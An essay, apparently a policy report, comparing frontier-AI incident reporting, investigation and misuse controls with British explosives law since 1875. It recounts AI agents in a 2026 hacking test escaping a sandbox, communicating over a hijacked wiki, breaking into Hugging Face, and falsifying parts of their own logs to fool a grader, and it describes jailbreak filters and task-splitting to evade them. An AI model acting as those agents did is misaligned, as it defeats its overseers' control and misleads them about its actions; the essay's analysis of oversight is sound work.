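In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards and placed them in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. Many copies of the models, working as agents, got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

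| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and forbidden access to the internet |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to an outage that agents have caused, without understanding what the agents have been doing; hacking tests later resume |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, announces it |
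| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

California did not require a report. A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining ground for requiring a report was deception, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

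This last point is open to doubt. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking. Sixteen days after the hearing, outside investigators reported that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records examined. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic marking system, and the state would still have had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

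If the incident had qualified, the 15-day limit would have made no difference in July, because OpenAI told the public within a day or so of making the connection. A wider trigger could have helped in May. Under a rule like section 63, which covered fires that hurt nobody, OpenAI would have had to report the first unauthorised access to the internet. Even with a 15-day limit, the state would have known by the middle of June, nearly four weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Officials might have done nothing with the report, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write it, and the people who handled the July outage might then have understood what was happening.

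*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that OpenAI notified the European authorities. The Commission could enforce the duty to report only from 2 August. OpenAI also reported an earlier incident, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that a Commission spokesman would not give the date of the filing, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed without undue delay.

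Several bills in Congress would widen the duty to report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses much the same four categories as California but counts a loss of control, or unauthorised access to the weights, even if nobody is harmed. Developers would have 72 hours to report, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would allow seven days and let the Commerce Department decide which events count. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* adds that the department would have to report the worst cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

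| Rule | Trigger | Time to report | The July incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1875 Act, section 63 | Any explosion or fire at a factory, magazine or store | At once | Reportable, by analogy |
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not reportable, according to the state |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report | OpenAI notified the authorities |
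| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Includes loss of control without harm | 72 hours | Probably reportable |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | For the Commerce Department to define | 7 days | Depends on the definition |

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The government's technical guidance on responding to incidents, published the same month, is voluntary.

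### Who investigates

The government can learn of an accident from a report, but finding the cause takes an investigation, and none of the laws in force requires an independent one. After the July incident, OpenAI investigated itself and invited in outsiders. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company's 37-page account and a 91-page outside analysis appeared on the same day.

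The outside analysis was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how their test was marked, not to steal the answers, as early accounts had said. Locking up the answers would therefore not have removed the motive.

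OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, and it excluded the company's response and its plans to prevent a repetition. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR said that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed except where the report noted it. As usual, METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

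The investigators published findings that embarrassed the company, so a reader's comment on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* is too harsh in arguing that a report produced on these terms "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". But the investigators had agreed not to examine what the managers knew in May and what the managers did about it, and a court under section 66 would have started with that question. California's attorney general has since opened an inquiry with legal powers, but it is presumably about whether anyone broke the law rather than why the models behaved as they did.

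METR had already proposed a more thorough process, which The Decoder describes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would log every incident in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, the company would retrain a model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

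### An accident board for AI

In September 2026 a group of experts called for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes the argument that "luck is no substitute for the law". The usual models for such an agency are the Chemical Safety Board and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. The new agency would have the power to demand records and question staff, and would publish its findings.

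The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would create a national system for reporting AI incidents, including events that only increased the risk of harm. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could all submit reports, but reporting would be voluntary. The bill would also set up an AI Risk Board to devise tests and good practice, but not to investigate accidents.

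Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, raises a political objection, arguing for independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. An accident board would be less politically dangerous than a licensing agency, since it could not stop a product or grant a favour. It could still come under political control, as the Chemical Safety Board's trouble with its funding suggests. Auditing would not replace an accident board, because an auditor checks whether the company followed its procedures, and in July the procedures themselves may have been the problem.

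Companies also worry about their secrets. NetChoice, a technology industry group, said that the auditing and data-sharing rules in a bipartisan bill could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The concern is reasonable, because METR's list of what investigators need includes access to training data, which is among a developer's most valuable assets. An accident board could inspect the data on the company's premises and leave the details out of its public report, but the board rather than the company should decide what to leave out.

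A harder problem is deciding what the board should investigate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that there is no agreed way to measure "loss of control" and that the meaning of "critical safety incident" is unclear. Everyone at Stowmarket could agree that there had been an explosion, but people could disagree about whether a model that submits a real form instead of a practice one is out of control or just confused. A law could avoid some of this disagreement by listing plain events, such as a model reaching a network that its developer had closed to it, and leaving the interpretation to the investigators.

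Compulsory reporting could also make companies look less carefully for problems, since they don't have to report what they haven't found. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a compromise from one supporter, Jeanmarie, in which companies would have to report the gravest events, such as deaths, but could choose whether to report near misses. Reporting the events of May would again have been optional under that rule. It would probably be better to require reports of near misses too, and to protect the people who make them, as far as possible, from punishment for what they say.

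### Whether AI accidents will teach anyone

All of this assumes that people learn from accidents. Explosives makers did so over a long time, and the American Table of Distances was based on more than 200 explosions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation, healthcare and industry collect data on near misses as well as accidents, and study both single cases and overall patterns. In May 2026, METR published 44 documented cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, which are the beginning of a similar record. But people can learn from an accident only if they notice it, can trace its cause, and survive it.

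Everyone within miles of Stowmarket would have noticed the explosion, but 55 days passed between the first unauthorised access to the internet, on 26 May, and OpenAI's discovery on 20 July that its agents had attacked another company. Hugging Face noticed the attack first because it was the victim. OpenAI could have found out much later if the agents had stayed inside its network or had taken something from a less watchful company. Some of the agents also tried to alter their own records. A model better at this could cause an accident that nobody recorded as one, so a low incident count may mean either that the models are safe or that they are good at hiding accidents.

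The cause of an accident is in some ways easier to trace for AI than for explosives. The explosion at Stowmarket destroyed the guncotton that investigators needed to explain it, and nobody can rebuild Building 602 and repeat the events of that morning. An AI developer that has kept the weights and records can repeat a test many times, changing one thing each time. But the records can be too long for people to read and hard to interpret. METR's team had about 1,300 extremely long records and had to rely on AI agents to read them, which it described as often unreliable. A small part of the agents' communication was missing. Even a complete record shows only what a model did and how it reasoned, while the reason it was inclined to behave that way may lie in months of training.

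Harm from the misuse of a model may be even harder to trace. An explosion leaves residue that a chemist can analyse, but if a criminal uses a downloaded model at home to plan an attack, there may be no record of it, and investigators may never learn that a model was involved.

Even after the worst explosives accidents, such as the ammonium nitrate disasters, the rest of the trade could learn from what happened, and the country could hold an inquiry and change the rules. Many AI accidents will be like this. The one in July cost money and damaged trust, and OpenAI cut its models off from the live internet within months. But an engineered epidemic, or a model that its developers could not shut down, might leave no opportunity to try again with better rules. One of the July investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning and "might be the last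 one we get".

Warnings also have to reach someone who will act on them. The TNT explosion at Ardeer in 1915 was a warning, but the government kept TNT exempt from the Act until after the explosions at Silvertown and Hooley Hill. OpenAI had its first warning in late May and restarted the hacking tests in July. The Victorians had decades to make such mistakes with a material that stayed the same, but an AI developer that takes two months to understand an incident may by then be training a more capable model.

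## Preventing theft and misuse

Parliament wrote the 1875 Act to prevent accidents. When bombings began in British cities in the 1880s, the Home Secretary, Sir William Harcourt, told the Commons that the Act was "not directed against persons possessing explosives with a criminal object", according to Hansard. Any private person could keep 15 pounds of dynamite, so ten people in one lodging house could lawfully keep 150 pounds. The occupier of registered premises could keep 60 pounds, and the local authority could not refuse to register him, however unfit he was. Harcourt pointed out that a man then in custody in Birmingham for making explosives could demand to be registered as soon as he was free.

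### The dynamite campaign of 1881 to 1885

The bombers were Fenians, Irish republicans who wanted to end British rule in Ireland. Between January 1881 and early 1885 they attacked barracks, railway stations and public offices, and finally the Tower of London and the House of Commons. Their bombs killed four people and injured 86.

Kenna's *‘One skilled scientist is worth an army’* reports that Irish-Americans planned and paid for the Fenian bombing campaign. A school in Brooklyn taught volunteers to make explosives in kitchens and back rooms from cheap, commonly sold materials, and by the early 1880s at least four of its students were at work in Britain and Ireland. History Ireland's *‘Scientific warfare or the quickest way to liberate Ireland’* explains that because these bombs were cheap and easy to make, they could arm thousands of Fenians and end their dependence on foreign powers for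 weapons.

Early in 1883 a man calling himself Whitehead rented a shop in Ledsam Street, Birmingham, and opened a wallpaper and oil business. Liverpool Mercury's *Dynamite Plot 1883* reports that he sold a few shillings' worth of stock in two months, went to church every Sunday and made explosives in the back kitchen. Detectives used skeleton keys to enter the shop at night. They took off their boots so he would not hear them, and two blistered their feet on something he had spilt. On 4 April they followed a man who took a heavy box from the shop to London by train. Police arrested the man that night and Whitehead the next morning. The box held nearly 200 pounds of explosive, according to the figure Harcourt gave the Commons in Hansard.

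Licensing factories could not have stopped Whitehead, because he never needed anything from a licensed factory. His own factory was illegal under the 1875 Act, but a fine of £100 a day was unlikely to deter someone planning to blow up public buildings. Other bombers avoided British factories by bringing explosives from abroad. The bombs left at London stations in February 1884, for example, contained American dynamite.

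It is not certain how the police found Whitehead. Birmingham's chief of police spoke of rumours in the neighbourhood. *Ledsam St & the Dynamite plot*, a local history forum post by postie, reproduces an old account of unclear origin that credits Gilbert Pritchard. In this account, Pritchard knew some chemistry, guessed what the deliveries to the shop were for, and told a friend who was a police sergeant. Whitehead had bought his ingredients from several firms, so each sale could have looked ordinary. According to the same account, Pritchard lost his job over the tip-off and received £50, while the sergeant received £200 and a promotion.

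### The Explosive Substances Act 1883

Police charged Whitehead under an 1861 law, which allowed at most two years in prison for making or keeping explosives to commit a serious crime. Harcourt thought this absurdly light. He introduced a new Bill on 9 April, both Houses passed it that night, and it became law the next day.

The *Explosive Substances Act 1883* made it a crime to cause an explosion likely to endanger life, even if it hurt nobody, with a maximum sentence of life. Making or keeping explosives with intent to endanger life carried up to 20 years. Under Section 4, anyone reasonably suspected from the circumstances of having explosives for an unlawful purpose faced up to 14 years unless he could show that his purpose was lawful. Anyone who supplied money, premises or materials for one of these crimes was as guilty as the person who committed it. Unlike the 1875 Act, the 1883 Act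 also counted the materials for making an explosive as explosives.

Lord Salisbury, who led the opposition in the Lords, objected that the Bill covered things that photographers, manufacturers and many other innocent people kept. According to Hansard, he accepted that the emergency was real but wanted a temporary law, not a permanent one passed in a panic. The Lord Chancellor replied that if the police had to wait until a bomber combined his ingredients, there might as well be no Bill. He added that the danger was also permanent, because people now knew how to make these substances. An innocent owner could explain himself, and no prosecution could go ahead without the Attorney General's consent.

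Salisbury was right that the Act was rushed, but the Lord Chancellor had the better argument about materials. Section 4 let the police act against a bomb factory in a back kitchen before it had produced a bomb, and without proof of a particular plot. Prosecutors used the Act in 1892 against anarchists in Walsall whose equipment included patterns for casting bomb cases, and guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service in England and Wales still covers sections 2 to 4.

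The campaign went on for nearly two years after the Act passed. Harcourt had told the Commons that British subjects who helped a plot from abroad would be liable when they came home, but that Parliament had no power over foreigners abroad. Many of the organisers were American citizens who stayed in New York. Even Whitehead went to prison for life under an older law, for treason felony.

In 1883 the government also began to check buyers of dynamite by introducing certificates of fitness. That May, MPs complained that sales in some mining districts had halved. Harcourt replied, according to Hansard, that the certificate was free and that the complaints came almost entirely from manufacturers. When one MP asked whether criminals had been buying dynamite from dealers, Harcourt admitted that nobody knew how people got hold of it, which was why he wanted a register.

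### From licensed places to licensed people

The United States eventually applied this idea to the whole trade. The Federal Explosives Act of 1917 required a licence to make, sell, buy or use explosives, with a separate licence for foremen who handed them out to workers. Officials could refuse or revoke a licence. The law applied only in wartime. Congress revived it in 1941 and ended its operation in 1947.

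A permanent law followed in 1970, after a wave of political bombings. Manufacturers, importers and dealers needed federal licences. Dealers had to keep records of their sales and could not sell to people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives or users of illegal drugs. Anyone who discovered that explosives were missing had to report it within 24 hours. But people buying explosives in their own state needed no federal permit. They filled in a form declaring that they were entitled to buy, and a prohibited buyer could get explosives by lying on it.

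The Safe Explosives Act 2002 closed this gap. Since May 2003 nearly everyone who receives explosives has needed a federal licence or permit. Small users can apply for a limited permit, which allows six purchases a year within one state. Managers must supply fingerprints and photographs, and the government checks the background of every employee who handles explosives. ATF's 8,955 licences and permits therefore cover many more vetted people. Hobbyists can still buy up to 50 pounds of black powder for antique guns without a permit.

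Thefts continued under these laws. ATF's fact sheet gives no current figure, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 205 reported thefts between January 2002 and February 2005, or five to six a month. That count is old and covers the period when the new permits were just coming in, so it is weak evidence of how well the 2002 law works. But it does show that a system with thousands of storage sites could lose explosives every week without anyone regarding it as a failure.

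### Ordinary materials

On 19 April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Terry Nichols had bought fertiliser for it from a farm supplier in Kansas under a false name. He and Timothy McVeigh had also stolen explosives from a quarry. The 1970 law covered the stolen explosives but not the fertiliser, which made up most of the bomb. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to register buyers and sellers of this type of fertiliser. The department proposed rules in 2011 but had not completed them a decade later.

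The European Union has gone much further in controlling precursors, the ordinary chemicals that people can turn into explosives. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars members of the public from buying or keeping the more dangerous ones above set concentrations, although a country can choose to license people for some of these. Before granting a licence, officials must consider whether applicants need the chemical, whether something safer would work, how they will store it, and whether they have a criminal record. Businesses and farmers can still buy these chemicals, but the seller must check the customer's identity and trade, ask what the purchase is for, and keep this information for 18 months.

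Shops can sell the other group freely. For both groups, shops must report a suspicious purchase, or a significant theft or loss, within 24 hours, so a tip to the police like Gilbert Pritchard's is now in effect a legal duty. Grounds for suspicion include a customer who cannot explain what the chemical is for, buys an unusual amount, or refuses to prove who he is. Online marketplaces must also report suspicious purchases.

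Anders Breivik's attack in Norway in July 2011, before the European rules existed, shows two ways such a system can fail. First, he registered a farm business to buy fertiliser without attracting attention, and his bomb in Oslo killed eight people. Second, customs officers had sent the security service a list of a Polish chemical dealer's customers months earlier. Breivik was on it for a very small purchase, but nobody followed it up before the attack.

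### Checking who uses a model

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can control misuse better than a dynamite dealer could, because it receives every request and can refuse it or close the account. The dealer could no longer monitor the dynamite once the customer took it away.

AI developers already make some checks like those on buyers of explosives. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves with a government ID before using some of its most advanced models through its API. In February 2026 it began giving verified security professionals wider access to its models' hacking abilities. Checking everyone this way would burden hundreds of millions of people who want help with emails and homework. The European rules on explosives precursors suggest a reasonable compromise, in which ordinary use stays open and customers have to prove their identity and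 purpose only for the most dangerous abilities.

A determined customer can get around identity checks. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. A customer who seems legitimate can also resell access, as a licensed blaster might resell dynamite.

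Filters on high-risk requests resemble the rules on explosives precursors. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters against 10,000 prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The filters cut the prompts' success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance, sixteen attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. The developer therefore needs to notice repeated attempts and close the account.

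Whitehead bought from several firms, and someone misusing AI can likewise divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, so a filter that checks one request at a time can miss the plan. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had divided its tasks this way when using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers also told the model that they were carrying out legitimate security tests. Anthropic detected the campaign and banned the accounts, but a few of the intrusions had already succeeded.

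A ban is also weaker than the loss of an explosives permit, which applies to every dealer in the country. A user banned by one AI company can go to another. Developers have no general duty to report suspicious customers to the police either. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account over violent content but did not tell the police, because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

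A 24-hour reporting rule might have helped there, but it would be far more intrusive for AI than for chemicals, because an AI company would be reporting what someone wrote in private, perhaps for a novel, rather than a purchase. Salisbury's objection about innocent people is stronger for AI. A duty to report only serious attempts to get help with weapons or attacks would be easier to justify, and the police would need enough staff to read the reports.

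Most criminal penalties for misuse already exist. British law punishes a cyberattack that causes serious damage to human welfare with up to life in prison, whatever tools the attacker used. Making or obtaining a tool for a lesser computer crime carries at most two years under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the same maximum that Harcourt found inadequate for explosives in 1883. Parliament could raise that maximum. A crime modelled on section 4 of the Explosive Substances Act 1883 would be harder to write, because millions of people have lawful access to capable models and having one is not suspicious. The crime would have to depend on other evidence, such as a list of targets or a model retrained for attacks. Many attackers would also be abroad, like the men who paid for the Fenian bombs.

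### What Britain's cyber agency saw in late 2026

Attackers in late 2026 were already getting round developers' controls. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November. The NCSC had observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining software built for authorised security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sold access to models that ran on developers' own servers, and attackers could use the open models without anyone granting them access.

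The agency added that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is evidence of misuse, but better passwords and prompt software updates can still largely defeat such attacks. Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents because AI could find old flaws on a huge scale. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in step with the flaws being found.

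### Weights can be copied

A bomber uses up his explosives and has to buy, steal or make more for the next attack. Once police seize a stolen case of dynamite, criminals can no longer use it. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can use it every day without using it up, and can give copies to thousands of others at almost no cost. Neither the developer nor the police can ever be sure that they have recovered every copy.

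This changes how much theft a regulator can tolerate. Suppose that fifty explosives stores each have a 2 per cent chance of a theft in a year. On average there will be one theft a year, and the thief gets the contents of one store. Now suppose that fifty organisations hold the same weights, with the same chance of theft. The probability that at least one copy gets out during the year is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64,

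and one copy is enough to supply everyone. These figures are only illustrative, but they are a strong reason to limit how many organisations hold the weights of a dangerous model, and to protect each copy far better than a dynamite store.

Theft of model weights is harder to notice than theft of explosives, because the original file stays in place and a stock count will not show a loss. A developer has to detect the copying from records of who opened the file and how much data was sent out. The rule that missing explosives must be reported within 24 hours would suit weights well. California requires a report of stolen weights only if death or injury follows, by which time the thief may have passed on many copies.

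Vetting the recipients of model weights is less effective than vetting buyers of dynamite, because a single dishonest or careless recipient can make the weights available to everyone. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download.

Many developers now publish their weights deliberately, which lets companies and universities study the models, adapt them, and run them on private data without sending it to anyone. These benefits are substantial, and in July 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. But publication removes every control described above except criminal penalties. The developer cannot check users, filter requests or close an account. Users can also remove the model's safety training,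 as researchers did in 2023 with the largest version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200.

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the leading closed models in late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the average gap since 2023 had been about three months. A year earlier, using different tests, it had put the gap at about a year. The open models may be further behind on real work than on well-known tests, which developers can prepare for. Even so, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model is likely to be available without safeguards soon afterwards, unless open developers withhold it.

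### Chips and large sites

The usual objection is that the explosives comparison makes control look too difficult. Whitehead made explosives in a kitchen, but nobody can train a frontier model in one. Training needs large sites, which governments can find, and scarce chips, whose sale they can control. Licensing developers is practical only because of these requirements.

It is a barrier to making the newest models, though, and it weakens steadily for any fixed level of ability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computation needed for a given performance in language models about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If C₀ is the cost of the first model to reach some ability and h is the halving time in months, the cost after t months is

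C = C₀ × 2^(−t/h).

The table shows how long the cost of matching the result of a $140 million training run at California's threshold would take to fall, if the trend continued and chip prices stayed the same.

| Halving time | Cost falls to $10 million | Cost falls to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | About 1 year 7 months | About 3 years |
| 8 months | About 2 years 6 months | About 4 years 9 months |
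| 14 months | About 4 years 5 months | About 8 years 4 months |

If small groups had to train the model themselves, the barrier might keep a given ability from them for three to eight years. Cheaper chips would shorten this. Open release shortens it far more, to the months between the first closed model with that ability and the first open one, because nobody then needs to repeat the training. A model with a trillion weights fits on about sixteen of the larger AI chips, which anyone can rent for roughly $50 an hour.

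Cloud companies could check who rents their chips, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring this for foreign customers. These checks would help with large training runs but would do little about someone running a downloaded model on sixteen chips, because that customer looks like any other small business renting a server.

Controls on open models therefore have to come before release. A developer can test the model with its safeguards removed and withhold the weights if it is too dangerous. It can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, much as a shop keeps restricted precursors off its shelves. In August 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit, and Britain's AI Security Institute trained models on data filtered to remove dangerous biology. The models were still bad at the subject after long retraining on the missing material, and filtering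 did not worsen their performance on other subjects. But they could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they were far smaller than frontier models. Filtering would be harder for hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack software is largely the same as that needed to write and repair it.

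## Judging whether the explosives regime worked

It is hard to judge whether the 1875 Act worked by comparing deaths from explosives before and after 1876, because Britain had no national count comparable to the one government inspectors published in their annual reports once the Act was in force. In *The Royal Gunpowder Mills, Waltham Abbey*, Taylor dates even the inspectors' first reliable figures to about 1885. Local historians have relied largely on parish burial registers for earlier deaths at the Waltham Abbey factory.

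The nearest thing to a total from before the Act is Earl Beauchamp's figure, given to the Lords in 1875, of 129 deaths in England and Wales from 1868 to 1870, or 43 a year. Munroe's *Notes on the Literature of Explosives* gives an average of 41.4 deaths a year for the decade to 1890, and The Colliery Guardian gives 55.1 for roughly the decade to 1913. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the Act saved no lives.

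The comparison is unfair to the Act. Beauchamp counted only serious accidents and left out Scotland and Ireland, while the later totals include miners who died while blasting, whom the Act did little to protect. The trade had also grown a great deal. Beauchamp's figure may depend heavily on one disaster. The Royal Institution's *Causes of accidental explosions in the 19th century* quotes a description of a Birmingham ammunition factory with open stoves in the middle of the powder sheds, where women cooked their dinners and shook loose powder from their aprons into the fire. An explosion killed 53 of them. This was probably the explosion at Witton in December 1870, in which case it accounts for about two-fifths of Beauchamp's total.

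People also began to report more accidents.

| Yearly average | Decade to 1890 | Decade to about 1913 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 137.8 | 425.3 | 3.1 times |
| People killed | 41.4 | 55.1 | 1.3 times |
| People injured | 102.6 | 430.7 | 4.2 times |

Reported injuries rose far faster than deaths, probably because people had started to report burns and cuts that they would once have ignored. From 1897, a new compensation law gave many injured workers a good reason to do so. If the cause had been more dangerous explosives or more people using them, deaths should have risen about as fast as injuries.

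HSE's *Archive of explosives incidents*, which covers Britain from the 1850s to 2018, would be the best starting point for a proper count of accidents. A researcher would still have to guess how many went unrecorded before the Act required occupiers to report them.

### Deaths where the Act applied

By 1912 the inspectors were counting deaths in manufacture, storage and carriage, which the Act controlled, separately from deaths in use. Explosives killed 35 people that year, only five of them in activities the Act controlled. In 1913 they killed 66, including 18 in those activities. Over the two years, more than three-quarters of the deaths happened outside the Act's control, mostly in blasting.

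A death rate allows for the size of the trade:

deaths per 10,000 workers = 10,000 × deaths ÷ workers.

For 1912 this gives 10,000 × 5 ÷ 15,956, or about 3.1. The figures for ordinary factories come from Hansard's *Factories and Workshops*.

| Workplaces | Year | Deaths | Workers | Deaths per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factories and workshops | 1895 | 455 | 4,103,485 | 1.1 |
| All factories and workshops | 1907 | 850 | 5,012,008 | 1.7 |
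| Explosives and fireworks | 1912 | 5 | 15,956 | 3.1 |
| Explosives and fireworks | 1913 | 18 | About 16,000 | 11 |
| Explosives factories | 1922 | 0 | About 8,600 | 0 |

The death rates for explosives workers are rough because the counts of deaths and workers may not cover exactly the same sites, and the worker figures for 1913 and 1922 come from the nearest available year. The average rate over 1912 and 1913 was about seven, or four times that of ordinary factories in 1907. That is high for a factory job but low for a trade in which one explosion, at Stowmarket in 1871, killed 28 people at a works employing about 130.

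The Evening Post's *Accidents Avoided* (1923) reports that 1922 was the first year without a fatal accident in any factory under the Act. The trade's workforce had fallen to about half its earlier size after the war, so there was also less work in which accidents could happen.

Accidents that caused death or injury in manufacture, storage and carriage rose from 27 to 47 in 1913. The rise followed a cut in inspections. One inspector was away, his replacement spent much of his time on miners' safety lamps, and the new explosives tests at Rotherham took up the department's time. The number of inspectors had not increased since 1897, although their correspondence had grown by 83 per cent. A rise in accidents of that size is unlikely to be pure chance, but manufacturers were also changing their recipes to pass the Rotherham tests, and one year of figures is not enough to separate the effect of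 those changes from the effect of fewer inspections.

### Safer products, larger factories and better chemistry

Even a clear fall in deaths after 1876 would not prove that the Act caused it. Most of the new explosives that Child describes were less than thirty years old when the Act passed, so manufacturers were learning to handle them while getting used to inspection.

Safer products are the best rival explanation. Munroe, an American naval chemist, reported in the early 1890s that nobody had recorded an authentic case of dynamite catching fire by itself since large-scale manufacture began. Newer explosives such as roburite and bellite were harder to set off by a knock. But newer products were not always safer, since the gelatine explosives that were replacing dynamite had caught fire spontaneously several times. Gunpowder, the oldest explosive, was still involved in half the accidents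 that happened during use in 1913, and killed 22 people.

Factories were also getting larger. Between 1885 and 1890 their number rose from 108 to 123 and their workforce from 7,484 to 9,820, so the average factory grew from 69 workers to 80. A larger firm could afford a chemist and more land between its buildings, but it might also have more people near an explosion, so the effect of size on deaths is uncertain.

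The effects of better chemistry are hard to separate from those of regulation. Manufacturers learned to wash acid out of guncotton for their own sake, but inspectors then used the heat test to catch those who did it badly. Safer batches were therefore due partly to the chemist who devised the test and partly to the law that required it.

One way to allow for these other changes is to compare factory deaths with deaths in use:

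relative change = (F₂ ÷ F₁) ÷ (U₂ ÷ U₁).

The measure is (F₂ ÷ F₁) ÷ (U₂ ÷ U₁), where F is the yearly number of deaths in manufacture, storage and carriage, U is the yearly number in use, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after the Act. If deaths in manufacture, storage and carriage had halved while deaths in use doubled, the result would be 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.25. There would then be a quarter as many of those deaths as expected if both groups had changed at the same rate. Growth in the trade and safer products should affect both groups, so their effects on the result would partly cancel out.

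For 1912 and 1913 together, F₂ is 23 and U₂ is 78, but nobody has reliable separate figures for the years before the Act. The method would also have to account for new mining laws, which changed how miners used explosives over the same period.

There is better evidence that the Act changed how people worked. In an 1872 report quoted in the *History of Explosives Legislation*, Majendie based his case for permanent inspectors on showing that manufacturers habitually disregarded the existing law. Twenty years later, a committee he sat on described private factories as noticeably more disciplined than the government's own.

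### The government factory outside the Act

The Royal Gunpowder Factory at Waltham Abbey, north of London, belonged to the War Office, so it was exempt from the Act. It is the closest British equivalent to an unlicensed factory of the same kind and period.

From 1871 until December 1893, accidents at the factory killed three people. If it had employed 900 men throughout, as it did by 1894, the death rate would have been about 1.5 per 10,000 a year, lower than the licensed trade's rate in 1912. On 13 December 1893, gunpowder exploded while men were pressing it into blocks, killing nine of them. The following May, about two tons of nitroglycerine blew up and killed four more. Including those deaths raises the rate to between seven and eight, about the same as the licensed trade's average for 1912 and 1913.

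After the first explosion the War Office set up a committee of inquiry, and MPs debated its report in May 1894. According to Hansard, eleven men had been working around four machines in one building, whereas private factories allowed only one machine to a room and no more than six people in the room with it. The committee found the searches for matches weak and ineffective. One foreman admitted that they did not bother much with searches at night, and another said he had repeatedly found live matches on the grounds. Colonel Lockwood, the local MP, concluded that the earlier record owed more to "good luck than to good management".

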